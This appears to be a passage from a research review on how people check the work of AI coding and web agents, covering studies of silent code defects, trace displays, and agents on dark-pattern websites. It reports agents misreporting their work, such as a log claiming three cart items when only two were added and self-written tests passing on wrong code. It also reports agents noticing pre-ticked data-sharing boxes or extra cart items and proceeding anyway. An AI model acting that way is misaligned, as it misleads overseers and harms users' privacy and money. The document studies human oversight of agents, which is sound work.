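In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), the participant never had a result that could have shown the defect. Typical generic checks were rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its own work. Such checks are also common outside the laboratory. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), a survey of research programmers, found that the most frequent check was running the code.

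To build this count, Dissanayake and colleagues classified participants' messages and test inputs by hand and combined the results with automatic logs. A second researcher independently classified about a quarter of the material and agreed with the first 75% of the time. Prediction 2 (each missed error belongs to one stage) requires independent judges to agree, so this result is encouraging, but the judges were classifying messages and tests rather than assigning each miss to one of Norman's stages. Most of the misses also do not fit the three stages of evaluation well.

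### Evaluation that starts with an action

Norman's three stages of evaluation start from what the system displays. In the billing task, no output showed the mishandled refund until somebody entered a refund. Before evaluation could begin, the participant had to form an intention (find out what happens to refunds), specify an action (enter a charge and an equal refund) and carry it out. These are the stages of execution, so evaluation here included an execution problem. Most participants who failed did so because they did not find the right test.

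Norman came close to this point in the example of a writer who changes the layout of a letter. To judge the change, the writer has to format the file and print it again, which Norman counted as a further intention with its own operations. This intention is easy to carry out because the same command shows the result of any layout change. A programmer, however, has to choose from an enormous number of inputs, most of which produce a correct answer even when the code is wrong.

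A revealing test is an *epistemic action* in Kirsh and Maglio's (1994) sense. It does nothing to finish the program, but the programmer knows more after running it. In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, they found that Tetris players make some moves to simplify the problem in front of them rather than to carry out a plan.

Earlier research on programming also found that getting evidence is hard. Ko's *Barriers to Successful End-User Programming* describes a study of more than thirty students learning Visual Basic. Their problems fell into six groups, including forming hypotheses about why a program behaved as it did and gathering information to test them. Ko and a colleague built a tool called the Whyline, which let users pick something their program had done on screen and ask why it had happened, or ask why something else had not. By supplying evidence automatically, it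 cut debugging time by a factor of eight in a user study, but those users already knew that their program was misbehaving. The Whyline would help less with a silent defect, because the user has seen nothing to ask about.

A defender of Norman could reply that the participants' problem was interpretation, because the faulty code was in the editor and anyone who read it closely enough could have seen that it ignored refunds. The operator who had to work out a rate from the water-tank meter had the same kind of problem. *Looks Fine to Me* cannot rule out this explanation. Its eye-tracking measured general patterns, such as how often participants' eyes moved, and these did not reliably distinguish caught defects from missed ones.

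### Judging assertions with everything on the screen

We should expect programmers to make mistakes often even when they can see everything they need and the only difficulty is interpreting it. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 86 Python programmers. An *assertion* is a line of code that states a condition that must be true and raises an error if the condition is false. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with a description of its purpose and an AI-written assertion about its result. They were told to assume that the function was correct and to judge whether the assertion was too.

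The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. They therefore caught only 49% of the incorrect assertions, when guessing between the two answers would have caught 50%. They accepted correct assertions more often than incorrect ones, so they weren't guessing, but they leaned strongly towards accepting. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

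The widest gap was for a function that returns the items two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. The incorrect assertion did not remove repeats from the first list. If the lists are 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion passes only if it returns two. Of the programmers who saw the correct assertion, 92% judged it correctly, compared with 10% of those who saw the incorrect one. As in the billing task, most inputs do not reveal the mistake, though one with a repeated item does so immediately.

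These results partly support the defender of Norman, because interpretation can evidently fail when nothing is hidden. But the programmers who found mistakes often did so by making up a test in their heads. In a follow-up study, ten programmers talked through 50 judgements aloud. They judged the assertion wrong 29 times, and in 18 of those cases they worked through an example that would break it. In 14 of the 18, they already suspected a mistake and used the example to confirm it. Perhaps silent defects are so hard to catch because people tend to look for a revealing example once they suspect a mistake, and a passing test gives them little reason to suspect one.

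The experiment also tested prediction 3, that showing the work better raises detection. Some assertions came with a comment explaining them in plain English. Kaufman and Murali preregistered their expectation that comments would help, so the comments can't be dismissed afterwards as never having been meant as an improvement. The programmers also had a definite goal, which a fair test of this prediction requires. Even comments that matched the assertion exactly did not significantly raise accuracy, although programmers spent about 20 seconds longer on those questions than on questions without comments.

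This is fairly strong evidence against prediction 3 as it stands. An exact comment reduces how much readers have to interpret, but they still have to compare the assertion with what the function should do, and that may have been the harder part. Comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions lowered accuracy compared with exact comments and raised confidence compared with no comment. That result fits the explanation based on unreliable reports better than it fits the two gulfs.

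### What a visible failure changes

Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants readily identified faulty code when the required tests failed. This agrees with prediction 1, that people miss errors far more often when there is no visible signal. When a test failed, participants also didn't have to find an input that revealed the defect, which most people in the silent condition failed to do, because someone else had already chosen one.

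The study doesn't show how large the difference is. Participants could not leave a task until the required tests passed, so there is no success rate for visible defects to compare with the 39% for silent ones. The visible defects were also much cruder. In the billing task, for example, the visibly wrong version returned an empty result for valid charges, which anyone running the program would probably have noticed without a failed test. Prediction 1 is about errors of similar difficulty, so a fair test would give both groups the code that ignores refunds, and give only one group a failing test that includes a refund.

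### Confidence and time

Participants were usually confident when they handed in faulty code. After 34 of the 43 failed attempts, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. These are not the same 34 attempts that ended without revealing evidence. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. Their confidence is understandable, because when a test passes without touching the defect, the programmer sees exactly what they would see if the code were correct.

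Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a little more informative. They rated their thoroughness at an average of 4.14 out of 5 for defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings were not measurably more thorough than others, so a manager could not use the ratings to identify careful reviewers.

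Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found something similar among students using a code-completion tool. Students who spent longer on its suggestions did better on questions that checked their attention. Part of the extra time in the defect tasks is a result of finding the defect, since the programmer then has to repair it and test the repair, so the difference doesn't by itself show that programmers should slow down. Time was also a poor guide to success when comparing tasks. Participants spent longer on average on the overlapping classes task, where one of twelve succeeded, than on the billing task, where nine did.

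In the assertion experiment, programmers only had to give a verdict, so their times don't include repairs. They took 123 seconds on average when they correctly rejected an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted one. Finding a mistake does seem to take more effort, though the difference is much smaller here.

### Skill, recent failures and low stakes

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results favour the expertise explanation over one based on Norman's mental models, which concern knowledge of the agent. The evidence is modest, because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and experience with other agents may not have transferred to one with planted mistakes.

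Dissanayake and colleagues do not break the stages down by skill, so it is unclear whether better programmers chose better tests or understood the results better. Better choice of tests seems more likely, because Kaufman and Murali found no link between accuracy and programming experience or knowledge of Python when participants already had the assertion. That comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies differed in many other ways.

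There is also some evidence for complacency. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure in the same round, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The agent's display was the same in both cases, so the two gulfs don't explain the drop, whereas complacency would, because people would be expected to relax after a success. But only six people were in the group with the intervening success, and they faced a different mix of tasks. The difference remained after adjusting for the difficulty of each task (p = 0.02), but one or two people behaving differently could have changed the result.

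The overall comparison shows no lasting benefit from a visible failure. Participants fixed 38.9% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after it. The 38.9% figure isn't a clean baseline, because everyone in the second round had already met a visible failure in the first round.

Participants improved between rounds, from 10 of 36 defects to 18 of 35. They were no more likely to make additional checks, but their checks more often produced revealing evidence (20 attempts, up from 15). They also understood the evidence better, recognising the defect in 19 of those 20 attempts, compared with 11 of 15 in the first round. The results they saw between rounds may have made them more suspicious. One participant who had failed a task began to think there "might be a trap in the questions". Practice could also explain the improvement, and the experiment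 cannot separate the two effects.

Some participants' comments fit the explanation that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. One said the tasks "felt low stakes" and so did not seem worth as much effort. Nobody would have lost money if the billing code had been wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues did not vary what participants stood to gain, so they could not measure how much this mattered. Low stakes would more easily explain the six attempts in which people stopped after the required tests than the 28 in which they made further checks that could not have revealed the defect.

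### Planted defects and real ones

The 39% success rate is unreliable as a general estimate because it averages six defects that the experimenters chose. Rates for individual defects ranged from 8% to 75%, so a different six could have given a very different figure. Each task also involved a single short function, whereas agents now often change many files at once. A larger change gives a reviewer more requirements to consider and more possible tests, so a test that reveals the defect is probably harder to find.

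Planted defects may also prompt a different kind of checking than an assistant's own mistakes do. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) analysed 2,636 sessions in which programming students worked with an AI assistant. Students more often clarified what they wanted when the assistant made its own mistake, and more often inspected and repaired the code when researchers had inserted a small bug into a nearly correct answer. The silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* were also small bugs planted in nearly correct code, so its findings may apply less to mistakes that come from misunderstanding the request.

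Real silent defects are common. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 developers, and 99.1% had at some time accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 changes to open-source software that had each introduced a defect, which developers fixed after a median of 88 days. In 129 of them, the defect produced a wrong result without an error message. Many of these changes had presumably passed a review by people who knew the software well.

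Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* sometimes tried to get the agent to find defects itself. One asked it to handle edge cases, and another had it write tests and then ran them. Results from Patel and colleagues suggest that this may not be enough. They asked eleven models to make the original 212 changes themselves. On average, the models completed the task and avoided the later defect in only 14.8% of cases, and popular sets of code-review instructions did not improve this rate. When told what the defect was, the models succeeded 91.2% of the time. Knowing what to look for was also the harder part for the human participants, who fixed 26 of the 30 defects they recognised through targeted checks.

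Tests that an agent writes for its own code can also pass when the code is wrong. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build software features over several stages, 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the benchmark's hidden tests of the new feature, barely more than the 50.4% of all stages that did. Running the agent again and comparing the answers may not help either. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, gave older models 50 programming tasks five times each. On 19 of the tasks, GPT-5 submitted a fix every time and every fix failed. Its failed fixes for a given task tended to resemble one another.

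A more promising approach is for the assistant to propose an input and the person to judge the result. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) evaluated TiCoder, an assistant that generates tests to help users work out whether code does what they want. Its users reported significantly less mental effort, perhaps because a test gave them something concrete to reason about. In the billing task, such an assistant might ask whether a charge of 40 euros and a refund of 40 should leave a total of zero. A participant who had never thought of testing refunds could answer that easily, but only if the assistant proposed the test.

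## Reviewing a web agent's record of its work

A programmer who doubts an agent's code can run it again with a different input, but someone who asks a web agent how much a museum membership would save them gets a single figure, which they can check only by repeating the search or reading the agent's trace. If prediction 3 is right that people notice more errors when the work is shown better, designers could improve oversight of web agents by redesigning the trace.

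Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, tried this in three studies published in February 2026. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with AI agents. The first study looked at how people checked an existing agent, the second tried three ways of summarising its work, and the third compared a new interface with the original.

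The agent was Magentic-UI. Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent* presents it as a prototype for studying human oversight. A lead agent writes a plan and passes each step to another agent that can browse the web, run code or read files. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) say that the trace follows the plan. Each step has a heading with the agent's actions listed under it, and the list collapses once the step is complete. A second panel shows the browser live and stores screenshots, which the user can open from the matching action. The trace ends with a final answer.

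Mozannar and colleagues tested the agent in April and May 2025. Using OpenAI's o4-mini model, it completed 82% of the tasks in WebVoyager, which involve 15 live websites, but only 28% of those in AssistantBench, which are questions that take a long search to answer. The second and third studies drew their questions from AssistantBench.

### Three tasks at once

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again if they didn't like the result. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

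| Task | Correct | Acceptable | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 8 | – | 1 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe website | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Work out what annual aquarium passes would save a family | 2 | – | 10 |

These are the final errors of the person and the agent together, so they don't show how often people failed to notice a mistake. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants missed this, and the other three noticed but still didn't get to the right answer. The 10 wrong results out of 12 therefore include both failures of evaluation and failures to repair a known mistake.

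In the one wrong pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent wrote in its log that it had added three items, and the participant read this and believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two. As on the *Royal Majesty*, checking a second source close by would have revealed the error. Agents falsely claim success in other settings too, and a reader who trusts the log has no reason to look at the cart.

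Participants complained that the trace was wordy and repetitive. Several looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the trace only if something in the answer seemed wrong. One noticed that the agent's aquarium prices did not come from the official website, but trusted the agent anyway. Mozannar and colleagues report what appears to be the same study, with the same tasks and quotations, and give the agent's average score on a standard usability questionnaire as 74.58 out of 100. Three quarters of the participants agreed that the agent was easy to use, though people can evidently find an interface pleasant and still fail to catch mistakes with it.

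### Three ways to summarise a trace

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three shorter displays by hand. The *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions as boxes in order. The *citation* display was a short written justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The *specification* display listed the requirements for a correct answer, without following the order of events, and had a tick beside each one the agent had met. It then listed the assumptions the agent had made. For a question about museum passes, for example, one assumption was that the family would not bring guests.

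Twelve participants saw a finished task and judged whether the answer was correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm. The full trace was always available. Eight of the participants had already taken part in the first study.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 427 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 294 seconds |
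| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 542 seconds |

The ranking is less secure than it looks because each display came with its own questions, and the mistakes in the specification may have been easier to find. The scoring also varied. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accepted "insufficient information" as a correct response for both of the wrong answers in the citation display, but for only one of the two in each of the other displays. Participants with the specification took longest and went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citation display. Some found the specification confusing because it didn't show the order of events, so it may have helped partly by prompting them to check the trace.

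### Why a sensible process was persuasive

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they most often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Another thought they could have followed a similar process themselves.

A summary of the process shows what the agent tried to do at each step, but not whether it did it correctly. In one task, the agent had to link to the latest version of the dog genome as of May 2020, but it linked to the wrong one. A chart showing that the agent searched for the genome, found a version and copied the link would look equally sensible whether the link was right or wrong. Comparison is the last of Norman's stages, but readers who approve of such a chart have compared the agent's method with their own rather than the result with the goal.

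A missing step in the agent's process can reveal a mistake. For another question, the agent had to find hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended. One participant rejected its answer because no step checked whether the reviewers had children.

The mere presence of evidence also persuaded some participants. Research on other AI systems has found the same tendency. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) describes an experiment in which people knew that the AI lacked crucial information. They agreed with it 77.3% of the time when they saw only its answer, and about 81.5% of the time when they also saw its reasoning. Longer reasoning had no more effect than brief reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust in flawed reasoning depended mostly on whether they agreed with its conclusion. They also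 tended to accept reasoning with a step left out, apparently because they thought the step was too obvious to mention.

### The new interface against the original

The third study was the fairest test of prediction 3, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues settled on the new design before testing it. The new interface kept the full trace and added the specification, highlights and a short summary. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption opened the passage and screenshot behind it.

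Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with each interface. Half of the answers were wrong. In one, the agent said a group would save $195 with passes to the Philadelphia Museum of Art, when the correct figure was $265. Participants had about five minutes per question, could use a web browser freely, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

| | Original interface | New interface |
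|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that people caught exactly as many wrong answers with the new interface as with the original. The whole difference in accuracy comes from two right answers that people using the original interface rejected.

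The confidence ratings are more worrying, because people using the new interface were about as sure of the wrong answers they accepted as of the right ones. With the original interface, they were much less sure of the wrong answers, so a low rating was a useful warning. Asking for a second check whenever a reviewer felt unsure would have caught some of the mistakes made with the original interface, but probably few of those made with the new one.

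This may be partly because participants checked what was easy to check. Nine of the twelve checked clear-cut details such as the arithmetic, but a sum can be correct even if the agent started from the wrong price. Others confirmed that the screenshots matched the text.

Some mistakes also can't be found in a trace, however clear it is. For one question, the agent had to find the highest-rated Isabelle Adjani film that met certain conditions, and it answered that no film did. The correct answer was *Nosferatu the Vampyre*. If the agent's search never found that film, a reader has to look for it outside the trace, just as a programmer has to invent the input that exposes a silent defect. All twelve participants said at least once that the agent had not been thorough enough. One said it was possible to check individual facts but not whether the search was complete.

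### Effect sizes and their intervals

Twelve people are too few for a precise result, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues reported effect sizes with intervals around them. Their measure, Hedges' g, is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a slight correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

For example, people who correctly rejected a wrong answer did so 41 seconds faster with the new interface. The times typically differed from their average by about 62 seconds, and 41 divided by 62 is 0.66. The correction reduces this to 0.65, which is written as −0.65 because the time fell.

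| Measure | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all judgements | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all judgements | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time to reject a wrong answer | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence, all judgements | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The results for accuracy and speed are both uncertain. The interval for accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain, and the interval for speed runs from a very large saving to a slight delay. Only the interval for confidence in wrong answers excludes zero, and it barely does so. This is weak evidence, because the study has nine intervals and one of them could easily exclude zero by chance. The calculation also treats the 22 judgements it uses as if they came from 22 different people, but only 12 people took part.

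### Does the result count against prediction 3?

The new interface did not help people catch more wrong answers. This counts against prediction 3, but a defender of the two-gulfs account could reply in several ways.

One good reply is that the study was too small. With 24 wrong answers for each interface, it could easily have missed a real improvement of 20 percentage points. But the result still doesn't support the prediction, and the much larger experiment with plain-English comments on assertions found no significant improvement either.

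Another reply is that participants could use the browser to do the task themselves. Someone who repeats the whole search doesn't depend on the trace, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that this may have reduced the differences between interfaces. Several participants said they would not make that effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake. If people don't repeat the search, a better display might help them more than it did in the study, but unjustified confidence might also do more harm.

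The most serious reply is that some of the ticks could be false. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand but followed the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the new interface showed a green tick. They acknowledge that these ticks may have raised people's confidence. The unreliable-reports explanation, unlike the two gulfs, implies that a clearer report won't help if it is false. The result fits that explanation better, although the study did not compare true ticks with false ones and so can't show how much the false ones mattered. The result also leaves open the narrower version of prediction 3, limited to displays that show correct information.

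The result also fits poorly with the explanation that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. If the new interface made checking easier, people should have accepted fewer of the agent's wrong answers, but they accepted 11 of 24 with each interface.

### Later trials

Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) built HANSEL, a tool that makes users less dependent on a web agent's account of its work. They examined 96 traces from web agents and found that the agents took about 12 steps per task, of which someone checking the work needed only 3. HANSEL picks out the web pages that the answer depended on and opens them live, with the agent's searches and filters still applied. If an agent looked for flats in Highland Park instead of Detroit, the user can see the wrong location and change it on the page.

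Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of them wrong, using HANSEL for four and a standard display with links for the other four. Both displays included the full record of the agent's steps. Participants had to correct the wrong answers as well as notice them. When they succeeded, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds without it. They corrected 19 of 28 wrong answers with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. Overall accuracy was 82% with HANSEL and 75% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Average confidence was 6.05 out of 7 with HANSEL and 4.82 without it, a statistically significant difference.

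As in the Microsoft study, people worked faster and felt more confident but did not clearly catch more mistakes. HANSEL shows real web pages, so false ticks can't fully explain why better displays do so little for accuracy. Zhang and colleagues observed that some participants mainly checked whether the agent had taken the expected actions, without examining whether those actions were correct. Their screen recordings also support the reply about redoing the task. People who reached the right answer began by ignoring the agent's answer and going straight to an outside browser about a quarter of the time with the standard display, but never with HANSEL.

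Wu, Wang and colleagues found a clearer benefit in *From Review to Reuse* (2026). Their tool, Trace2Flow, turns a finished trace into a graph in which each box is an operation and each line shows where its output went. The user can open a box to see its input and output. Twenty people reviewed agents' work on office tasks. They correctly judged that the work had gone wrong in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and in 7 of 23 with only the chat, a statistically significant difference.

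| Mistake | How it appears in the graph | Caught with chat only | Caught with graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent treated a fictional place in a CV as European | It doesn't; the error is in the CV's content | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Request mixed up where two groups of articles should go | Each group leads to the wrong place | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Request left out a separate list of non-fiction books | A branch is missing | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
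| Agent read the old reviews but did not use them to filter out repeats | A line between two boxes is missing | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

This result is compatible with the second Microsoft study, even though the flowchart did worst there, because Trace2Flow was tested mostly on missing or misdirected steps, which a graph shows well. It helped much less with the fictional place, where the steps were in order but the agent had misjudged a fact. The participant who spotted the missing check in the Yellowstone task also used the flowchart to find a gap in the process.

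The trial has two limits. First, all the work that participants reviewed contained a mistake, so a display that merely made people more suspicious would have scored well. Second, the chat showed a checklist of steps and the final output but not each step's inputs and outputs. The graph therefore provided more information as well as a clearer arrangement, and Prediction 3 concerns only the arrangement.

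Wu and colleagues also found that people did best when they compared sources, for example by checking the output against the request. Participants judged correctly in 17 of the 23 sessions in which they did this, but in only 1 of the 10 in which they looked at the output alone. Careful people may be more likely to compare sources, so these results don't prove that doing so caused the success.

Other recent trials provide less evidence about how well people detect errors. *ReTrace* (2025) compared two visual layouts of a model's reasoning with the raw text, but the questions were so easy that people judged 17 of 18 answers correctly with the raw text. Some participants still said that the tidier layout made them more confident. *AgentGUI* (2026) measured how quickly and accurately eight people could look up information in a trace, not whether they noticed errors in it.

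On this evidence, prediction 3 is too broad. A designer should say which mistakes a display will make visible, then test whether people catch more of them. For a graph, those are mistakes in how steps are ordered and connected. A display that only makes a trace quicker to read can't be expected to help people catch a misjudged fact or a search that stopped too soon.

Newer models have surpassed the ones used in all these trials. The second Microsoft study used OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, and the third used GPT-5, released in 2025. The HANSEL trial used traces from OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Newer agents make fewer mistakes, so their users will see wrong answers much less often than the participants did. If Bainbridge was right that people stop watching a system that almost never fails, users may also catch a smaller share of those wrong answers.

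### When people change their minds about what is correct

The aquarium task in the first study is also relevant to prediction 5 (people can't evaluate a result against a vague goal, even when the display shows everything). The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the request had not specified which to use. Of the three participants who noticed the price differences, one wanted the calculation to use the average price, one the highest price and one only weekend prices.

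The agent also had to decide whether the family lived in Washington State, whose residents pay less. It consistently assumed that they did not for the aquarium, where residents have to tick a box, but that they did for the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page. Only two participants noticed the assumption about the aquarium, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching. Seven participants had added preferences to the agent's plans before it started work, but that did not help with choices they hadn't thought of.

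This matches prediction 5, but it isn't a proper test of it. The trace was long and hard to read, so people may have missed the assumption because of the display. There was also no comparison group that had settled the details of the goal first.

Some of what participants did also conflicts with prediction 5. Five revised their goals after seeing what was available, for example by adding items from the restaurant's menu to their order. Others changed the format they wanted once they saw the output. Looking at the agent's work helped these people decide what they wanted, whereas under prediction 5, people need to know what they want before they can judge the work. Norman allowed for this when he noted that people can start from an event instead of a goal.

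Changing standards also make it hard to count errors. One participant saw that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and called that "probably good enough". An experimenter who recorded this as a missed error would be wrong, because the participant had noticed it and didn't mind. The second and third studies mostly avoided the problem by using questions with one accepted answer, but they also left out most of the errors that prediction 5 is about. Even then, three participants in the third study disagreed with some of the agent's assumptions and said they would have chosen differently for themselves.

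The list of assumptions was among the most popular parts of the specification display, and two people in the second study used it to find errors. It may partly make up for vague goals, because it shows users choices they had not considered and lets them object. Participants in the third study thought it would be more useful in daily life than in the experiment, where the family trip to the museum was hypothetical.

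## Watching a web agent on manipulative pages

Someone who watches an agent work can stop it from making a mistake, instead of only discovering the mistake afterward in the trace. According to OpenAI, its ChatGPT agent asks for confirmation before high-impact actions and has a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise it on certain websites.

Watching an agent live is a useful test of the two gulfs because the user can evaluate the work as it happens. If a problem is visible on the screen and people still let it through, the likely reasons are inattention, poor timing or awkward controls.

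Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested agents on *dark patterns*, which are page designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. In one example, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o had to subscribe to a content creator. The page had a checkbox about sharing personal data for advertising, whose label began "Do not leave this box unchecked if you would not like to avoid". The agent concluded that it had to consent in order to subscribe, and ticked the box without asking the user.

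### Six agents on sixteen websites

Tang and colleagues built 16 mock websites, each with one dark pattern and one task, such as buying paper towels or cancelling a membership. They tested four general-purpose models connected to a browser (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) and two commercial web agents, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use. All six could give up on a task if they got stuck, or decline to continue.

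Claude 3.7, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude Computer Use each avoided 10 of the 16 patterns. Of the other six, Claude Computer Use stopped to ask the user about four and fell for two. Operator did best, avoiding 11 and stopping to ask about the other five. Most agents identified the manipulation in their written reasoning in three or four tasks, and none did so in more than six.

Agents could avoid some patterns by luck. In several shopping tasks, one product had a lure such as a countdown timer, and buying any other product counted as avoiding it. GPT-4o avoided the emotional wording on one product this way, and its only stated reason was that it was choosing the first item with a reasonable price.

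Agents that noticed a problem did not always act on it. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek both noted that a box consenting to data sharing was ticked, but left it ticked. Claude 3.7 also saw an extra item in the shopping cart and went ahead with the purchase. Tang and colleagues concluded that agents put finishing the task first when protecting the user would take extra steps. They inferred this from the agents' stated reasons, which may not reflect what caused the behaviour.

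### People alone and people watching

For the second phase, Tang and colleagues recruited 22 people. Each did eight of the tasks alone and watched Operator do the other eight. The researchers did not tell them the study was about dark patterns.

Participants watched recordings of Operator, so they could only simulate overriding the agent. They could pause a recording or skip the task to show disagreement, and letting it play counted as approval. They could not untick a box or scroll down the page themselves.

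People avoided the dark pattern in 127 of 176 attempts (72%) when working alone and in 148 of 176 (84%) when watching Operator. Results were better with watching on ten of the 16 patterns and worse on two, and people avoided the other four every time in both conditions. Tang and colleagues say that people were less likely to fall for 14 of the patterns when watching, but that count includes the four ties.

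Operator accounts for much of this success. On the 11 patterns it had avoided by itself, the supervisor only had to not intervene, and the pattern failed in 119 of 121 attempts. Supervisors did worst on the five patterns where Operator had stopped to ask. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Tang and colleagues report.

| Pattern | What the page did | Avoided alone | Avoided when watching |
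|---|---|---|---|
| Bad default | Ticked a data-sharing box in advance | 4 of 12 | 8 of 10 |
| Trick question | Worded a data-sharing box confusingly | 5 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Forced disclosure | Made data sharing a condition of subscribing | 3 of 12 | 5 of 10 |
| Hidden information | Put a data-sharing clause deep in a scrolling box of terms | 2 of 10 | 4 of 12 |
| Forced registration | Demanded an account before the user could comment on a video | 4 of 10 | 3 of 12 |

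On these five patterns together, people succeeded in 29 of 55 attempts when watching the agent and 18 of 55 when alone. This is an improvement, but in the other 26 attempts the supervisor did not prevent the harm, even though the agent had stopped to ask before doing any.

These failures don't clearly contradict prediction 1, that people miss errors far more often when there is no visible signal. A request for confirmation signals to the user that a decision is due, but not that something is wrong with the page. The request was also weaker in the recordings than it would be in real use, where Operator would have waited for an answer.

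Supervisors did much better on the two checkboxes (17 of 21) than on the other three patterns (12 of 34), which people could avoid only by giving up the task. Some of the approvals counted as failures may have been deliberate choices to accept the pattern in order to finish the task. Some people who accepted a pattern when working alone said they were willing to trade privacy for free services. The personal data was also fictional, so participants had nothing to lose by sharing it.

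### Narrowed attention and mental load

Tang and colleagues argue that watching an agent narrows people's attention to what it is doing, takes mental effort and leaves them feeling less in control. Their evidence comes from interviews and questionnaires. They did not track participants' eyes, as researchers had done with pilots, or use a standard measure of workload.

Four participants said they had looked only at the product the agent selected, and two had looked only at the settings tab it opened. Another said of the products on a page, "I did not even see other ones." After watching Operator, participants reported no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. With 176 attempts in each condition, this seven-point gap could easily be due to chance.

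The six participants who looked only at the agent's choice overlooked emotional wording, scarcity claims or an overwhelming number of options. But supervisors avoided all three patterns every time. Someone who looks only at the product the agent chose won't be tempted by a countdown timer on another one. Tang and colleagues counted 17 instances in their interview coding in which people avoided a pattern without noticing it because of the pace or the limited view.

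Narrowed attention can still do harm that the avoidance rates don't measure. One participant accepted the agent's choice of trash bags, then went back to the website and decided they might be too small. This is relevant to prediction 5 (a vague goal defeats evaluation). A shopper who hasn't decided on a size can work out what they want by comparing products, but a supervisor who sees only one product can't make that comparison.

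The evidence of mental load is more direct. The display had one panel for the agent's plan and another for the browser. Eight participants described switching between them, and often missed actions because the page changed quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. One assumed that it had picked the cheapest product and asked whether that was correct. Having to work out the reasons for actions they could see widens the gulf of evaluation. But Tang and colleagues tested only one display, so they can't show that a clearer one would have led people to stop more of the agent's mistakes.

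Participants felt less in control mainly because Operator made choices for them. They were frustrated when it picked one of several suitable options without asking them, and one participant wanted it to list its top three choices and wait for a decision.

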